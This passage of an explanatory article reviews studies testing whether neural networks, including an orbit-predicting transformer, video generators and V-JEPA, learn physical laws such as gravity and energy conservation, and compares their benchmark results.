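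To find out what the network had learned, they developed the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others when the data fit many. The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers list the quantities that should matter under the law, called the state. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, and fine-tune the model on a few examples of it.
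3. They record the model's answers for new inputs.
4. They repeat this with many invented tasks and check which inputs the model treats alike.

Because many rules fit a handful of examples, the probe compares a model's answers across different states instead of marking each answer right or wrong. If two planets have nearly the same mass, position and velocity, a model that relies on those quantities should give nearly the same answer for both on every task. Across 100 invented tasks of 100 examples each, the transformer often gave different answers for very similar states. It also often gave similar answers for states that were very different.

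Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

This formula includes neither the distance nor the second mass. Its value always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force would be less than twice the weakest. In the simulations, the planets' average distances from their suns ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's, and this range alone makes gravity vary by a factor of up to (42/0.3)² = 19,600. When a simple model received the true state directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample.

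The strange formulas are probably not rules stored in the network. Symbolic regression fits a formula to whatever predictions it is given, so poor predictions can easily produce odd formulas that vary between samples. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence than the formulas.

A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so one could object that no model could infer the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses stay constant, the model then only had to learn how force depends on distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both moved noticeably. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, correctly makes the force weaker with distance, but at the wrong rate. Doubling the distance should divide the force by 4, but the formula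 divides it by 2.7 when the distance goes from 1 to 2 and by about 22,000 when it goes from 10 to 20.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a network can predict motion accurately without learning the physical law. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of moves, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often produced a board that was wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move does little to make a network distinguish boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, a network can predict a planet's next position from the shape and timing of its orbit without computing a force.

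A network with more physics built in can do better. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network designed around Newton's laws of motion recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. As in the theorems about unseen combinations, success relied on assumptions built into the model as well as on the data.

### Simulated motion outside the trained range

An earlier study, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), trained video generators on simple two-dimensional simulations: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. The generators received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the balls' velocities, and produced the frames that followed.

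For the ball at constant speed, a generator trained on three million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the trained range of sizes and speeds, of which measurement error alone accounted for 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, even though the ball only has to keep moving the same distance in each frame. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a smaller generator, it was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

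Models generalised better to new combinations than to new values, as in the experiments on rendered images. Kang and colleagues made scenes in which four of eight types of object fell and collided, which gives 70 possible sets, and withheld ten sets for testing. When the training data contained six of the other sets, people judged 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible, compared with 10% when it contained 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

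Kang and colleagues argue that the generators copied the closest training example instead of applying a physical law. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a generator sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction for no physical reason. Another generator, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball immediately after the frames it was given. The researchers compared attributes in pairs and found that colour had the most influence on which training examples a generator followed, then size, velocity and shape.

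These are good examples of generators learning particular motions rather than a law. But the generators had at most 456 million parameters and were trained only on simple shapes, so larger generators trained on real video might behave differently.

### The same law with different geometry

In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine video generators that were current in September 2026. Each received a picture of a ball at the start of a track or ramp and generated the motion that followed. The researchers changed only the visible geometry, keeping the physical law and the ball's starting state the same, and compared the videos with a physics simulation.

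Without friction, a ball's speed v at height h follows from the conservation of energy:

v² = v₀² + 2g(h₀ − h),

where v₀ and h₀ are its starting speed and height and g is the strength of gravity. A ball released from rest can't rise above h₀, because v² would have to be negative. In the generated videos, balls crossed 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than their release point. The prompt did not ask for this; it only described a ball moving along the track under gravity.

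Motion on wavy tracks suggested a possible cause. A real ball is fastest at the bottom of a valley, where it has fallen furthest. In eight of the nine generators, the ball was fastest somewhat earlier, closer to the steepest part of the slope. Its speed apparently depended only on the slope nearby and the slopes it had just crossed. Such a rule can produce convincing motion over small bumps, but it does not limit how high the ball can climb.

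In another test, the ball had to bounce off three deflectors in a row. Seven generators kept the scene stable enough to score. None of the videos from the four open-weight generators showed the exact sequence of three contacts, compared with 12–24% of videos from the three closed generators.

A generator could fail this test while following a consistent law with the wrong values, for example if its balls were less bouncy than real ones. Li and colleagues checked this by fitting bounciness and friction to each generator's videos of single bounces, then using those values to predict its three-deflector videos. Only six generators produced enough usable bounces. The fitted values improved the predictions for just one of them, whose error fell only from 27.4 degrees to 23.9. Wrong values for bounciness and friction therefore don't explain the failures.

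A video generator may produce a correct outcome for reasons that have little to do with physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) asks whether a generated apple falls because of the scene's dynamics or because the prompt said it would. Li and colleagues tested this with a tray below the deflectors. When the prompt named the tray as the destination, six of the seven generators brought the ball there in 98–100% of videos. When the researchers simulated the ball's motion from its state after its last correct contact, it reached the tray 14 to 76 percentage points less often than in the videos. With a neutral prompt, the ball reached the tray in the videos 33 to 96 points less often, although this was partly because the balls moved more slowly and some clips ended too soon.

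The requested length of the video also affected the motion. In three of the four generators tested, the ball's motion took almost proportionally longer in a longer clip. Stretching a fall from three seconds to eight makes gravity look (8/3)² = 7.1 times weaker, and the measured values differed by factors of 5.6 to 7.3. A realistic value for gravity at one clip length is therefore poor evidence that a generator has learned the strength of gravity.

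### Model size and the change to real scenes

*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of clip length by comparing two objects in the same video. If two balls fall from heights h₁ and h₂, their falling times t₁ and t₂ must satisfy h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)². A ball that falls four times as far should take twice as long, even if the whole video is in slow motion.

For most of the eight phenomena in the benchmark, the researchers calculate two quantities, a and b, that should be equal, and score the video as

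S = 1 − |a − b|/(|a| + |b|).

For example, two blocks of different mass should slide down identical ramps in the same time. If they take 2 and 3 seconds, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The best of six generators averaged 0.419 over the eight phenomena, although all six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that larger networks are not more physically consistent, but their own results are more favourable to size than that. Here are some of the scores for two families of generators, with sizes in billions of parameters (B):

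| Test | Cosmos-2.5, 2B | Cosmos-2.5, 14B | Wan2.2, 5B | Wan2.2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.378 | 0.365 | 0.220 | 0.540 |
| Bouncing | 0.272 | 0.179 | 0.158 | 0.504 |
| Sliding with friction | 0.078 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.709 |
| Momentum in collisions | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.017 |
| Average of all eight | 0.148 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.419 |

In both families, the larger generator had a higher average than the smaller one, and Wan's average doubled. But the larger generator did worse on momentum in both families. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models may differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

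The lowest scores are hard to interpret as timing errors. If a score of 0.078 for sliding blocks came from a single video, one block would have taken about 25 times as long as the other. More likely, many videos scored zero and others had moderate scores.

*Apple-π* (2026) tested 11 models that generate videos or images on 400 cases from classical mechanics, of which 243 were simulations and 157 were real recordings. All 11 scored lower on the real cases. The gap was larger for Wan2.2, which scored 0.310 on simulations and 0.224 on real recordings, than for Seedance 2.0, the best video generator in the study, which scored 0.487 and 0.459.

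The laws are the same in both sets, so *Apple-π* attributes the drop mainly to trouble with realistic images. But the real cases are not copies of the simulated ones and could be harder for other reasons. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by building eight of their scenes on a table and photographing them for the first frames. For six of their nine generators, the results stayed within the normal variation between runs. The balls broke the same physical laws in the photographed scenes, so the unnatural look of rendered pictures can't be the main reason for the failures.

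### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test infants by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. In one such event, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to V-JEPA, a model that does not generate pictures.

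Researchers train V-JEPA by hiding parts of a video and having it predict a representation of the missing parts rather than their pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact texture of grass. In the test, V-JEPA predicts the representation of later frames from earlier ones. Garrido and colleagues use "surprise" to mean the distance between this prediction and the representation of the actual frames. V-JEPA passes if surprise is greater for the impossible video in a pair than for the possible one.

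V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50%, and untrained networks did little better. A smaller version trained on only 128 hours of unique video exceeded 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. On a private IntPhys test set, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online.

V-JEPA was trained on ordinary videos, such as cooking tutorials, and not on the benchmarks. The IntPhys result is therefore strong evidence that something the model learned from familiar sources carried over to new ones. The scores are somewhat inflated, though, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best result for each model and property.

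The knowledge that carried over seems to be mostly about objects rather than forces. V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but was close to chance on collisions and on objects passing through each other. On gravity, one version scored 75% in GRASP, against 55% for untrained networks, but had no clear advantage in InfLevel-lab. The researchers suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn about them. An opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), also questions whether watching is enough. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats this as an open question and concludes that current video generators capture regularities associated with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

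### Whether a wrong video means wrong perception

A generator can produce a wrong video even if its internal representation contains the right cause. It must also turn that representation into pixels, keep the objects intact and follow the prompt, and an error in any of these can spoil the motion. Similarly, the whale model's features separated orcas from humpbacks far better than its original readout did.

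In one *Apple-π* task, models had to pick the right physical law from four options and write it in the final frame of a video. Wan2.2 scored 0.009, although random guessing would pick the right option a quarter of the time. The score also depended on whether the model could draw a readable formula, so it is weak evidence about whether Wan2.2 represents the law. GPT Image 2, which generates still images, scored 0.824 on the same task. It scored only 0.406 when it had to show the resulting motion in a series of frames, so identifying a law and producing motion that follows it are evidently different abilities.

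Difficulty with drawing can't explain all the failures, however. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also asked vision-language models whether finished videos obeyed the relevant law, a task that requires no drawing. The best of the four models, Gemini 3 Flash, answered correctly about 66% of the time. It scored 84% on sliding blocks and 90% on springs, but only 47% on rolling cylinders. Garrido and colleagues found that VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks when they measured only its prediction error. None of these models is a video generator, so their failures don't establish what the generators represent.

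Accurate prediction does not reliably show that a model has learned a physical law. The orbit transformer predicted positions almost perfectly but did not extrapolate as if it used Newton's law. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models doesn't apply to this transformer, because the theorem requires good decisions under a wide range of interventions, not just accurate predictions.

Most of the 2026 tests also measure prediction rather than perception. They give a generator a single still picture and have it generate what happens next, whereas perceiving a force means inferring it from the motion it causes. A more direct test would show a model videos of balls falling under different strengths of gravity and train a linear probe to read the strength from the model's representation. Researchers would then test the probe on strengths and objects missing from its training data. To check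 whether the model uses this information, they could change it inside the network and see whether the predicted motion changes accordingly. They would also have to make the scale and frame rate clear in every video, because a slow fall can mean weak gravity, a large scene far away or slow-motion footage.
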